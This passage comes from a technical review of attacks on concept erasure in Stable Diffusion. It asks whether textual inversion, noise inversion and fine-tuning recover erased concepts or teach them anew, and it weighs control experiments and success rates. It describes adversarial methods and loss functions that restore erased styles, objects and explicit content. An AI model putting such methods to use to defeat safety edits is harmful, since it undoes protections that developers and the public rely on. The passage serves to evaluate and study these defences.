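Other theorems seem to contradict this. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved that there is a transformer that, given a suitable prompt, can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function as closely as desired, provided the function has no abrupt jumps. Petrov and colleagues proved a similar result in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024). Their result needs only one attention head per layer, according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025).

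However, these proofs use transformers built for the purpose. In their first paper, Petrov and colleagues built one that can output any sequence of $N$ words in response to a single vector of $N$ numbers. Each number encodes one word, and the weights only read them off in order, so all the knowledge is in the vector. Ordinary training doesn't produce weights like that. The guarantee doesn't hold for an arbitrary transformer, and Wang and colleagues constructed sets of examples that a given single layer can't memorize, however long the prompt is.

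*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that, with near certainty, a long enough prompt can make a one-layer transformer approximate any reasonably smooth function $f$, even when its weights are random and untrained rather than specially chosen. The task is simpler than Wang's, since the layer has to return only one number for one query point $x$.

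The construction is worth following because it is teaching in its purest form. Suppose we have $n$ examples, each a point $x_i$ with its answer $y_i \approx f(x_i)$. A classical way to estimate $f(x)$ is to average the known answers and give more weight to nearby points:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2h^2}}$$

The width $h$ sets how near a point must be to carry much weight. Attention is also a weighted average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations for each prompt vector that makes the query attend to it as if it were at $x_i$ and read $y_i$ from it. A further term makes the query's attention to itself negligible. The prompt now contains all the examples, and the network only computes the average.

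The number of prompt vectors needed to teach this way rises steeply with the complexity of the task. For the smoothest functions that Hsu and Lai consider, the expected squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of prompt vectors and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the query can vary. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many vectors when $d$ is 2, and about 2,000 times as many when $d$ is 20. An attack that fits a single vector uses far fewer than this kind of teaching requires.

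It is also unclear whether an optimizer would find such prompts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tuned prefixes for GPT-2, a language model, with its weights set at random, and they did barely better than always giving the most common answer. But Hsu and Lai cite a 2025 study by Wang and Lin in which fitted prompts made random transformers memorize finite sets of examples. The review of universality results says that an approximation guarantee doesn't mean a model can learn the prompt in practice.

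### From transformers to the denoiser

None of these theorems covers the denoiser in Stable Diffusion, which mixes attention with convolutions and runs dozens of times for each picture, but some of the reasoning carries over. If only one encoded word changes, Petrov's equation holds unchanged in cross-attention, and the new vector pushes each region in the direction $W_V s$ by an amount that depends on the region.

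Two differences give the input more influence than Petrov's analysis suggests. The values in cross-attention come only from the text, so an attacker who controls every encoded word controls everything these layers deliver, within the range of the fixed matrices. The effect also accumulates, because a small push at an early step changes the half-finished picture that the denoiser works on at the next step. Petrov and colleagues note that even in a language model, a simple push can have complicated effects once later layers process it.

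Teaching a concept through a fitted word is also harder than fitting a StyleGAN input, which only had to produce one picture. The word has to change the denoiser's prediction in the right way for every noisy latent and at every step. This means the attacker needs the denoiser to compute a new function of the half-finished picture. The text can't change the convolutions that compute this function, so most of the drawing has to rely on what the weights already do.

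### Counting the numbers

The size of the input gives a rough idea of how much information it could carry. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a picture's latent is a 4 × 64 × 64 array, or 16,384 numbers.

| Input that the attacker controls | Size | Compared with the picture's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Three words from the vocabulary of 49,408 | about 47 bits | – |
| One embedding | 768 numbers | about one twentieth |
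| Starting noise | 16,384 numbers | the same |
| Full text input (77 vectors of 768) | 59,136 numbers | 3.6 times as many |

The first row follows from $3 \times \log_2 49{,}408 \approx 47$ bits. Ten bits are enough to pick one of a thousand categories, so three words are more than enough to identify a concept that the model knows. One embedding, stored at 16 bits per number, is 12,288 bits, about 260 times as many as the three words.

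These figures are upper limits on the number of different inputs, and many inputs may give the same picture. Petrov and colleagues freely varied one input vector to LLaMA-7B, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and found 46,812 different ten-token continuations. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token sequences.

The number of adjustable values in a prefix doesn't determine what those values can make the model do. On the digit-counting task, Petrov and colleagues adjusted exactly as many numbers in the model's weights as a twelve-vector prefix contains, and accuracy rose to 92%, while the prefix stayed at 0%. The count also doesn't strictly limit how much information a prefix can carry unless the numbers have limited precision. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a specially built transformer that can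 approximate a continuous function as precisely as desired with a fixed number of prompt vectors. The extra information needed for a closer approximation has to go into more digits. An optimizer working on Stable Diffusion can't keep adding digits, because ordinary computer arithmetic has limited precision.

If the starting noise stays fixed, an attacker who can change only one embedding can't make the model produce every possible picture. The latents the attacker can reach form a set of at most 768 dimensions in a space of 16,384, so almost every possible picture lies outside it. But an attacker who wants a French horn doesn't need a particular picture. A vast number of pictures show one, and the set only has to include some of them.

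In concept inversion, the embedding must also work from many random starts, because the fitting averages over random noise and each test begins from fresh noise. The embedding has no room for the details of one photograph, and whatever it leaves unspecified varies with the starting noise. The thirty photographs that Pham and colleagues used for an object come to 491,520 latent numbers, or 640 for every number in the embedding. After the averaging, the embedding mostly retains what the photographs have in common. Noise inversion can carry an entire picture in the input because it fits one starting noise to one picture and doesn't need to work from other starts.

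So the attack can't work by passing the generator copies of the example pictures. That counts against only the simplest version of the teaching explanation, because a capable generator may need no more than what the pictures have in common.

### An embedding that must exist

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that changes only the text encoder, so researchers can test the attack on a denoiser that certainly knows the concept. Training repeatedly searches for a vector that brings the concept back when placed before the concept's name, then adjusts the encoder so that this input no longer works. A second term in the loss keeps unrelated prompts working as before.

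AdvUnlearn is hard to attack, but that doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. An attack that searches for adversarial words succeeded on Van Gogh's style in 2% of cases, compared with 36% for ESD. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder and leaves the denoiser, which generates the image, exactly as it was. Anyone with the weights could therefore undo the erasure by putting the original text encoder back.

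Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, attacked AdvUnlearn at a later point in the model. They left the text encoder out and fitted its *output*, the full set of encoded vectors $c$ that the denoiser receives. One of their two searches minimized

$$\tilde L(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c^*) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

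Here $\theta'$ is the erased model's denoiser, $\theta$ is the original model's denoiser, and $c^*$ is the original text encoder's output for the concept's name. With AdvUnlearn the two denoisers are identical, so setting $c = c^*$ makes the loss zero. Beerens and colleagues point out that a working embedding is therefore guaranteed to exist.

Their other search fitted the true noise, as textual inversion does. They ran each search 500 times per concept and generated one image from each result, using erased models that Zhang and colleagues had released. Zhang and colleagues had tried ordinary textual inversion, which fits a word's embedding at the *input* of the altered encoder. The table gives success rates in percent. The two studies used different test procedures, so only large differences between the columns are informative.

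| Concept erased with AdvUnlearn | Encoder output fitted, true noise | Encoder output fitted, original's prediction | Word embedding fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 92.8 | 92.0 | 28 |
| Church | 96.6 | 100.0 | 36 |
| Garbage truck | 96.2 | 92.4 | 44 |
| Parachute | 46.6 | 44.8 | 48 |

The parachute figures are surprisingly low for a search with a known solution. The same two searches reached 91.2% and 99.4% on ESD, even though its denoiser was changed. Scoring may be part of the reason, because the guaranteed embedding does only as well as the original model's own prompt, and the classifier recognized some concepts poorly even in the original's pictures. But scoring can't explain the Van Gogh results, where the original scored 99.4% and the searches reached only 92% to 93%, so the optimizer at least sometimes fails to find an embedding as good as one that exists.

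Abdal and colleagues had seen the same thing in StyleGAN. They used the generator's reproduction of a picture as the new target for their search, and repeated this seven times. After the first round an exact solution existed, because the generator had just produced the target. The pictures still lost detail with each round, and Abdal and colleagues suspected that the search was converging slowly around a local optimum.

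No such guarantee exists for the last column of the table. The fitted word has to pass through the altered encoder, which may not turn any word embedding into vectors that make the denoiser draw a church. A failure could mean that no working embedding exists or that the optimizer didn't find one. Attacks limited to real words did even worse, at 0% to 14% on styles and objects.

A search that finds a working input proves that one exists, but a failed search may have missed one. So although no theorem guarantees a working embedding for a model never trained on French horns, a failed search wouldn't show that there is none.

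Working embeddings also seem to be plentiful. Beerens and colleagues searched from many random starting points and found an embedding that produced Van Gogh's style close to each one, in the erased models as well as the original. They took this as a sign that erased models are vulnerable almost everywhere. But it could also mean that an input with 59,136 adjustable numbers has enough freedom to build the style from other things. Comparing with the original model can't show which explanation is right, because the original knows Van Gogh.

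Zhang and colleagues were not surprised that textual inversion beat the word-based attacks on AdvUnlearn. They explained that it can represent objects absent from a model's training data, which would mean the attack teaches the concept anew. But their model's denoiser can still generate images in Van Gogh's style, so the attack could have recovered that style without teaching it.

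## Controls on models never trained on the concept

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a fitted word can represent objects missing from a model's training data. Pham and colleagues had already tested this in 2023, in two experiments on concepts they expected a model to lack. In both, textual inversion worked "significantly worse" than it did for concepts the training data covered well.

These two experiments are a large part of the case that successful attacks recover old knowledge. But they are small, and Pham and colleagues present the results as sample pictures, without success rates.

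### Four film characters

One experiment used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters: Sonic the Hedgehog, Miles Morales, Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. The last three are spider-powered heroes from the same series of animated films.

Pham and colleagues searched LAION-5B, the public collection of captioned web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, to find out which characters the model had probably seen. Their search tool uses CLIP, a network that turns similar pictures into nearby vectors, to find the pictures in the collection closest to a given picture of a character. The searches returned many near-copies for Sonic and Miles Morales, only a few for Gwen Stacy, and none for Spider-Man 2099. Pham and colleagues attribute the last result to his film coming out after LAION-5B. When they fitted a new word to each character, the words for Sonic and Miles Morales worked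 much better than the other two.

The search doesn't prove that the model was never trained on images of Spider-Man 2099. He has appeared in comic books since 1992, and Gwen Stacy has since the 1960s. A search that starts from a film image finds similar images and may miss comic-book drawings of the same character. The experiment therefore compares characters that appeared often in the training data with characters that appeared rarely or not at all.

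The two rare characters are variants of Spider-Man, so the model's knowledge of him could explain any partial success of the fitted words. But that knowledge should also have made the characters easy to teach, since the vector only had to specify how their costumes differ from the usual Spider-Man costume. The method worked on Miles Morales, who is also a variant of Spider-Man. The poor results for the other two therefore count against the teaching explanation, at least for detailed costumes and a single fitted vector.

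However, a costume is a demanding test, because a picture of Spider-Man 2099 with the wrong markings looks like a failure. A French horn with the wrong number of valves may still pass an image classifier. Pham and colleagues judged the characters by eye and the erased objects by classifier, so we can't use the character results to estimate a false-positive rate for the object results.

The missing rate matters because "significantly worse" could mean a control rate of 50% or 10%, and a successful attack is much stronger evidence that the erased model retained the concept if the rate is 10%.

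### A missing digit

For the other experiment, Pham and colleagues trained their own models, so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. They trained one diffusion model on all ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and another on the same collection without the digit 0. Textual inversion on zeros worked worse on the model trained without them.

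This is the right design for a negative control because it keeps the concept the same and compares models that have seen it with models that haven't. The film-character comparison keeps the model the same and changes the concept, so a character might do badly just because its costume is hard to draw.

The main weakness of the digit experiment is its scale. Teaching relies on a generator that can combine many things it already draws, and a model trained on only nine digits has very little to combine. Its training included closed loops in 6, 8 and 9, but didn't require a general way of placing curves on a page. Its failure may show only that a narrow generator is hard to teach, and a broad one could still be easy. The digit model is a better control than the random network that Xiang and colleagues consider, but it is very far from Stable Diffusion.

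The choice of digit might matter as well. A 7 looks much like a 1 with a longer bar, so a model that had never seen a 7 might be easier to teach than one that had never seen some other digit. Leaving out each digit in turn and scoring the results with a digit classifier would take little compute and measure the false-positive rate.

### A generator that had never seen a painting

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) repeated the control on a much larger model in *Opt-In Art*. They had built this text-to-image generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, mainly to find out whether a generator has to be trained on paintings before it can learn an artist's style. It has the same general architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but was trained only on photographs.

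The training data came from a large set of photographs with machine-written captions. A program first removed the 4.7% of pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". It then used CLIP to measure how close each picture was to a list of art terms and discarded the closest, another 16.7%. About 9.11 million photographs remained.

One of the researchers checked random samples of 10,000 pictures by hand. Before filtering, 315 contained artwork; afterwards, 71 or 72 did (the paper gives both figures), mostly sculptures, logos and installation art. The number of paintings fell from 36 to none, though finding none in 10,000 is still compatible with up to about 2,700 paintings in the whole filtered set. By comparison, Ren and colleagues estimate that the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 included more than 191 million with artwork.

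They also kept art out of the other parts of the model. They trained the autoencoder from scratch on photographs and replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP and was trained on pictures as well as text. The new encoder comes from BERT, a language model trained only on text. That text may mention that Van Gogh painted sunflowers, but BERT's training included no images showing how he painted them.

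Ren and colleagues then fitted a new word to a set of Van Gogh paintings, as Pham and colleagues had suggested. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could produce his style this way, but Blank Canvas Diffusion couldn't.

Ren and colleagues take the failure as further confirmation that their model has no prior knowledge of art. The filtering is much better evidence, because a failed search could have missed something. The experiment is more useful as a check on the attack, since concept inversion didn't produce a false positive on a full-sized generator that almost certainly lacked the concept.

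This is better evidence for recovery than the missing digit, but it covers only one style, shown in a few pictures. The two generators also differ in more than their exposure to art. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from about 600 million pictures and took 150,000 GPU-hours to train, against 11,432 for Blank Canvas Diffusion. On a standard set of everyday photographs, Blank Canvas Diffusion scored 23.60 and Stable Diffusion scored 12.54 on a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Because Blank Canvas Diffusion is weaker and has a different text encoder, it might be harder to teach it any concept through a fitted word.

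An easy check would be to fit a word to a subject from photographs. Ren and colleagues taught their model to draw one particular barn from seven photographs, but they used DreamBooth, which retrains the weights. If a fitted word could also capture the barn, the failure with Van Gogh would have to come from the lack of paintings in the training data.

The bigger difficulty is that Blank Canvas Diffusion lacks far more than an erased model does. Erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion leaves what it learned from Monet, Gauguin and millions of other paintings. The erased model can still produce thick brushstrokes, swirling skies and bright yellows, so a fitted vector would only have to combine them. In Blank Canvas Diffusion, the vector would also have to supply the general look of a painting. A matched control would be a generator trained on every painter except Van Gogh, and it could well be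 easier to teach Van Gogh's style to that model than to Blank Canvas Diffusion.

### Other evidence from frozen weights

Ren and colleagues also tried StyleAligned, which transfers the style of a reference picture to new ones without any training. They scored the results with a network that measures how closely two pictures match in style. StyleAligned scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 on Blank Canvas Diffusion. A reference picture carries much more information than one fitted vector, but style transfer still worked much less well on the generator never trained on art. StyleID, another training-free method, also performed poorly on Blank Canvas Diffusion.

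However, 0.22 isn't a complete failure, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 got the same score when Ren and colleagues gave it the artist's name. So a generator with frozen weights that was never trained on paintings may be able to reproduce some of a style from its input, though much less than a generator already trained on art.

Some heavily edited models also resist words fitted by textual inversion. Lu and colleagues ran this attack on seven kinds of erased model, for ten objects and three art styles. Three of the erasure methods change the denoiser aggressively. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept. The task-vector method first trains the model towards the concept, then moves the weights the opposite way. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model against them. The table compares these with three milder edits. Its last column shows how often the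 classifiers recognized other concepts, a rough measure of how well each model still generates images.

| Erasure method | Erased concept after textual inversion (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the low figures as thorough removal. The figures also suggest that a fitted word can't teach the concept to every working generator, since it reached only 6.2% on a task-vector model that still drew other things recognizably 60% of the time.

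The three models' resistance is evidence against only the strongest version of the teaching explanation. These models could be harder to teach than a model never trained on the concept. They are damaged, which could make them worse at learning from a fitted word, and their developers trained them specifically against the concept.

### The same paintings, with the weights free to change

The main experiment in *Opt-In Art* succeeded, whereas the fitted word failed. Ren and colleagues taught Blank Canvas Diffusion the styles of 17 artists with an adapter that changes the denoiser's weights. They used between 9 and 50 paintings per artist, about 22 on average.

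The adapter uses a technique called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The program leaves an existing weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Because $B$ and $A$ are thin, they contain far fewer numbers to learn than $W$. Ren and colleagues added such matrices to attention, linear and convolution layers in the later part of the denoiser because they expected the earlier layers to affect overall composition more than style.

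Each painting has a caption $C$ that describes only its content, such as people walking by a river. A second version of the caption, $C^*$, adds "in the style of V* art", where V* stands for a rare word with no established meaning. The program then minimizes

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t, C^*, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \;+\; w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t, C, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(X_t, C, t) \rVert^2$$

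where $X_t$ is the noisy painting, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta'$ are the adapter's. The first term is the usual training loss, and it teaches the model to reproduce the paintings when the style phrase is present. The second term keeps the model's predictions unchanged when the phrase is absent, so that the style attaches to the phrase and not to rivers. It makes a large difference. In a test that applied the styles to existing pictures, the style score was 0.14 without the second term and 0.29 with it at the weight of 50 that Ren and colleagues chose.

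Ren and colleagues had people judge the results, as well as testing them by computer. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two other pictures matched the style better. The researchers kept the 42 of 88 workers who passed a check on whether they were judging by style, which left 2,242 answers.

In text-to-image generation, participants preferred the adapted Blank Canvas Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. The adapted model's style score was 0.34, and Stable Diffusion's was 0.22. Participants preferred the adapted model to Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned only 31.5% of the time. In comparisons with real artworks, they picked the adapted model's pictures 17.5% of the time and those of Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name 11.1% of the time.

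The 76.2% is less impressive than it looks, because one model had about twenty paintings to learn from and the other had only a name. In a fairer comparison, Stable Diffusion was given the same adapter, and participants rated the two models about equally at restyling existing pictures. Stable Diffusion's training on more than 191 million pictures with artwork gave it little advantage when both models had the same paintings to learn from.

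Ren and colleagues also showed the painter Alan Kenny pictures from an adapter trained on 11 of his works with his permission. He found the compositions weak but said, "I see me in them, yes, very strongly".

The researchers then estimated which training pictures had most influenced each result. For an imitation of Picasso, the top five were all example paintings. For imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were ordinary photographs. These estimates are approximate, but they fit the idea that a generator can build a new style largely from what it learned from other pictures.

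A small set of examples can teach a capable generator a concept it has never seen. But the adapter in *Opt-In Art* changes the model's weights, which concept inversion leaves fixed, so that result doesn't show that a fitted word teaches styles. The paper's own test with a fitted word suggests that it doesn't.

Fitting a word failed and training an adapter worked, although both used the same generator and the same Van Gogh paintings. The failure therefore can't be due to too few paintings, or to an autoencoder that can't represent brushstrokes, since training the adapter left the autoencoder unchanged. The difference must lie in what each method can change.

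The change to the weights doesn't have to be large. Adapters whose matrices $BA$ had rank one did at least as well as adapters of rank 64, with style scores of 0.29 and 0.21 respectively. UCE also makes a rank-one change when it erases a single name, but it edits only the matrices that process the text. The adapter also changes convolutions, which operate on the half-finished picture and which no text input can alter. The missing ability to paint may have to be added in these convolutions.

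### Fine-tuning erased models

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, test whether erasure is permanent. They used ESD and UCE to erase the ten Imagenette objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore them by briefly fine-tuning the denoiser. They argue that if a concept returns quickly and easily, it must have been dormant.

One of their two attacks is DreamBooth, which trains the model for 500 steps to produce a few example pictures in response to a rare word. A second term in its loss has the model go on reproducing ordinary pictures of the broader category. Their other attack, which they call ESD-Attack, runs ESD backwards for about 200 steps. It trains the model's response to the concept's name towards

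$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\big)$$

where $c$ is the name of the concept, such as "church", $c^*$ is a broader term, such as "building", $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The table gives the percentage of object pictures that a standard classifier recognized.

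| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

In their text, Liu and Zhang report 59.03% for ESD-Attack on UCE, but the ten results in their table average 48.80%. In the case they timed, both attacks took under seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

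Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. That may well be true, but the DreamBooth results can't establish it, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they don't know, such as what a user's own dog looks like. Liu and Zhang call it a potential paradox that personalization methods can bring back what erasure removed, but it isn't one if the methods are teaching the concept again. They didn't run the same attack on a concept that Stable Diffusion had never learned, which is needed to distinguish recovery from relearning.

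Liu and Zhang propose a formal criterion under which a concept "is not genuinely removed" if a small change to the weights, together with a changed prompt, gives the model any chance of producing it. In *Opt-In Art*, a small adapter makes Blank Canvas Diffusion paint like Van Gogh, so the model meets this criterion even though it never had his style. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a model that kept a concept from one that never had it.

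The style scores also suggest that the model learned a good deal from the examples. Liu and Zhang measured how well the pictures matched a description of the style, and the original model scored 0.226 for Caravaggio. After ESD and then DreamBooth, it scored 0.971. If the attack had only recovered what the model already knew, it's hard to see why the score would be four times as high as before the erasure. However, the measurement may be unreliable, since CLIP scores of this kind are usually around 0.2 to 0.3.

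ESD-Attack could be better evidence, because its target contains the concept's name and no example pictures. Whether it is depends on which model computes the target. Liu and Zhang describe the signal as coming from within the erased model, but their formula uses $\theta$, while they write the erased model's weights as $\theta'$.

The way ESD works suggests that the original model supplied the attack's target. In a model erased with ESD, the word "church" steers the picture away from churches, so adding that model's own difference would push the pictures further from them, yet the attack brought ESD models back to the original accuracy. If the target did come from the original model, the attack copied the concept from a model that still had it, and its success shows nothing about what the erased model had kept.

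Fine-tuning gives much clearer evidence when the new training pictures don't show the concept. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes work by George and colleagues, who fine-tuned erased models on arbitrary other concepts, starting with those closest to a target concept, and checked when the erased content came back. It came back consistently for every erasure method they examined. Pictures of related things might help a model draw a French horn's parts, but they can't teach it which shape the words "French horn" refer to, so that knowledge most likely came from the erased model itself.

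*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that, after further fine-tuning, some erased models generated an erased concept when prompted for something else. One model that had cars erased generated a car when prompted for an airplane. This happened with ESD, UCE and two other methods in at least one of the tests, while three other methods appeared robust. If the fine-tuning pictures contained no cars, a model that had never seen a car could not have made this mistake.

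These findings suggest that models erased with ESD and UCE retain the concept, but they come from fine-tuning experiments. Even if a concept survives in the weights and fine-tuning brings it back, concept inversion could produce the same pictures by teaching the concept anew through a fitted word.

### The cassette player

One comparison in Pham and colleagues' results works a little like another control. Of the ten objects they erased, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already bad at generating one, the cassette player. Before erasure, the classifier recognized only 6.4% of its attempts, compared with 68.6% for the chain saw, the next lowest. The attack on the erased model did as badly on cassette players as the original model had.

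| Erasure method | Cassette player, named (%) | Cassette player, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.4 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Negative prompt | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| SLD (medium strength) | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The mean for the seven attacked models is 5.7%. For the other nine objects, the attack averaged about 64%.

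The attack didn't draw cassette players much better than the original model did, which at first sight favours recovery. The attacker had thirty example pictures of cassette players, as for every other object. If those pictures had taught the model the concept, the original model's weakness at cassette players shouldn't have mattered much, because the fitted word would supply the concept. An attack that only recovers what the model knew can't do much better than the original.

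But the classifier could also be the reason for these scores. It chooses among the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which include "tape player", "cassette", "CD player" and "radio" as well as "cassette player". Since only the classifier's first choice counted, a good picture of a cassette player would count as a failure whenever the classifier preferred "tape player". If this happened often, both the original model and the attacked ones would score badly even if their pictures were good.

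Liu and Zhang's results make this explanation more likely. On cassette players, their original model scored 6.75%, and after DreamBooth, ESD scored 5.00% and UCE 9.00%. DreamBooth changes the weights to fit example pictures, so it can add a concept as well as recover one. On the other nine objects, scores after DreamBooth averaged about 52% for ESD and 64% for UCE. If the only problem were that Stable Diffusion had never learned cassette players properly, DreamBooth should have raised the scores, but it hardly did.

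This evidence isn't conclusive, because DreamBooth did badly on some other objects too. It reached only 15.00% on golf balls with the model erased by UCE, although the classifier had recognized 93.25% of the original model's golf balls. Still, scores for cassette players stayed below 10% in the original model and after both fine-tuning attacks on both kinds of erased model. A classifier that rarely chooses the "cassette player" label would explain all of these low scores.

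Running the classifier on real photographs of cassette players, including the thirty that the attacker used, would show whether it caused the low scores. If it labels most of them as tape players or radios, the low scores can't be used to judge the attack. If it recognizes most of them, then fitting a word to thirty pictures failed to teach Stable Diffusion an ordinary household object, and the case for recovery is considerably stronger.

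## Reconstructing pictures from starting noise, with an untrained network as control

Noise inversion gives the attacker much more freedom than textual inversion does, because it fits one starting noise, as large as the picture's latent, to one picture. The attacker supplies the picture that the erased model is supposed to be unable to draw. This makes it much harder to rule out that the attack teaches the concept anew. Yet researchers have used noise inversion to draw some of the strongest conclusions about what erased models retain, and one group has measured how often the attack succeeds on an untrained network.

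### Running the sampler backwards

Some samplers add no randomness of their own. With DDIM, the standard one of this kind, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. At each step the sampler treats the current latent $z_t$ as a mixture of a clean latent and the noise $e_t$ that the denoiser predicts. It solves the first equation below for the clean latent $\hat z_0$, then uses the second to mix a slightly cleaner latent:

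$$z_t = s_t\,\hat z_0 + n_t\,e_t, \qquad z_{t-1} = s_{t-1}\,\hat z_0 + n_{t-1}\,e_t$$

The weights $s_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $n_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ set the shares of picture and noise at step $t$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean latent to nearly 0 for the starting noise.

Noise inversion begins with the latent of the given picture, $z_0$, and works back to the starting noise. Rearranging the two formulas gives the noisier latent in terms of the cleaner one:

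$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c), \qquad a_t = \frac{s_t}{s_{t-1}}, \quad b_t = n_t - a_t\,n_{t-1}$$

Because $z_t$ is on both sides of the equation, the program needs the denoiser's prediction for a latent it hasn't computed yet. Standard DDIM inversion uses the prediction for the previous latent instead, which is nearly right if the steps are small. After about 50 steps the program has a starting noise $z_T$, and sampling from it should reproduce the picture.

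A model can reconstruct a picture from starting noise without having learned what the picture shows. With small enough steps, deterministic sampling is reversible for any denoiser whose predictions vary smoothly with its input, so every latent has a starting noise that leads to it. A picture of a French horn therefore has such a starting noise in the original model, in the erased model and in a model never trained on French horns. The search may still fail to find that noise, because small errors add up over 50 steps.

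The models could differ in the kind of noise that leads to a French horn. If erasure had made French horns very improbable, the noise that produces one might not resemble the output of a random number generator.

### Measuring how ordinary the noise is

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for this difference. They tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced by nine erasure methods, covering six concepts: churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench (a freshwater fish), Van Gogh's style and explicit content. For every picture of an erased concept, they computed a starting noise, using the picture's caption as the prompt, and then generated a picture from that noise.

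They asked two things of the result. The new picture had to match the old one, which they measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a scale in decibels on which 10 more means a tenth of the squared error. They counted 25 dB or more as high quality. The starting noise also had to be likely under the normal distribution from which a sampler ordinarily draws. For an array of $k = 16{,}384$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

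$$\mathrm{NLL}(z_T) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert^2$$

Genuine random noise scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. Inverted noise rarely matches this exactly, even for harmless pictures, so Rusanovsky and colleagues used a ratio called the relative distance:

$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

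$E$ is the set of pictures of the erased concept, $R$ is a reference set of everyday photographs, and $\mathcal N$ is genuine random noise. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far you have to shift one distribution to turn it into another. A ratio near 1 means the noises for churches are about as ordinary as those for everyday photographs. A model that had forgotten churches should give a high ratio, and Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate good erasure with a value of 43.

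The highest value they found was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD (their appendix gives 2.43). Reconstruction was also good for every method, so they concluded that the models had not forgotten the concepts. They ran the same test on the original model, and its results were very close to those for ESD.

| Concept | PSNR, ESD / original (dB) | Recognized, ESD / original (%) | Relative distance, ESD / original |
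|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.76 / 28.71 | 96 / 96 | 2.00 / 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93 / 28.97 | 84 / 82 | 1.86 / 1.98 |
| Parachute | 32.47 / 32.47 | 98 / 96 | 2.43 / 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.41 / 31.41 | 78 / 78 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.27 / 27.61 | 88 / 88 | 1.77 / 1.76 |

We would expect this result if ESD left the model's visual knowledge alone, but also if the test didn't depend on that knowledge. Several details suggest the second explanation. On tench, the original model and all seven erased models scored exactly 31.41 dB, a limit probably set by the autoencoder, which none of the methods changes. The relative distance also varies more between concepts in the original model, from 0.52 to 2.17, than between the original model and ESD. Rusanovsky and colleagues take values below 1 as a sign that a model has not really forgotten, but the original model scores 0.52 for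 tench, so a low value may just reflect what pictures of tench look like.

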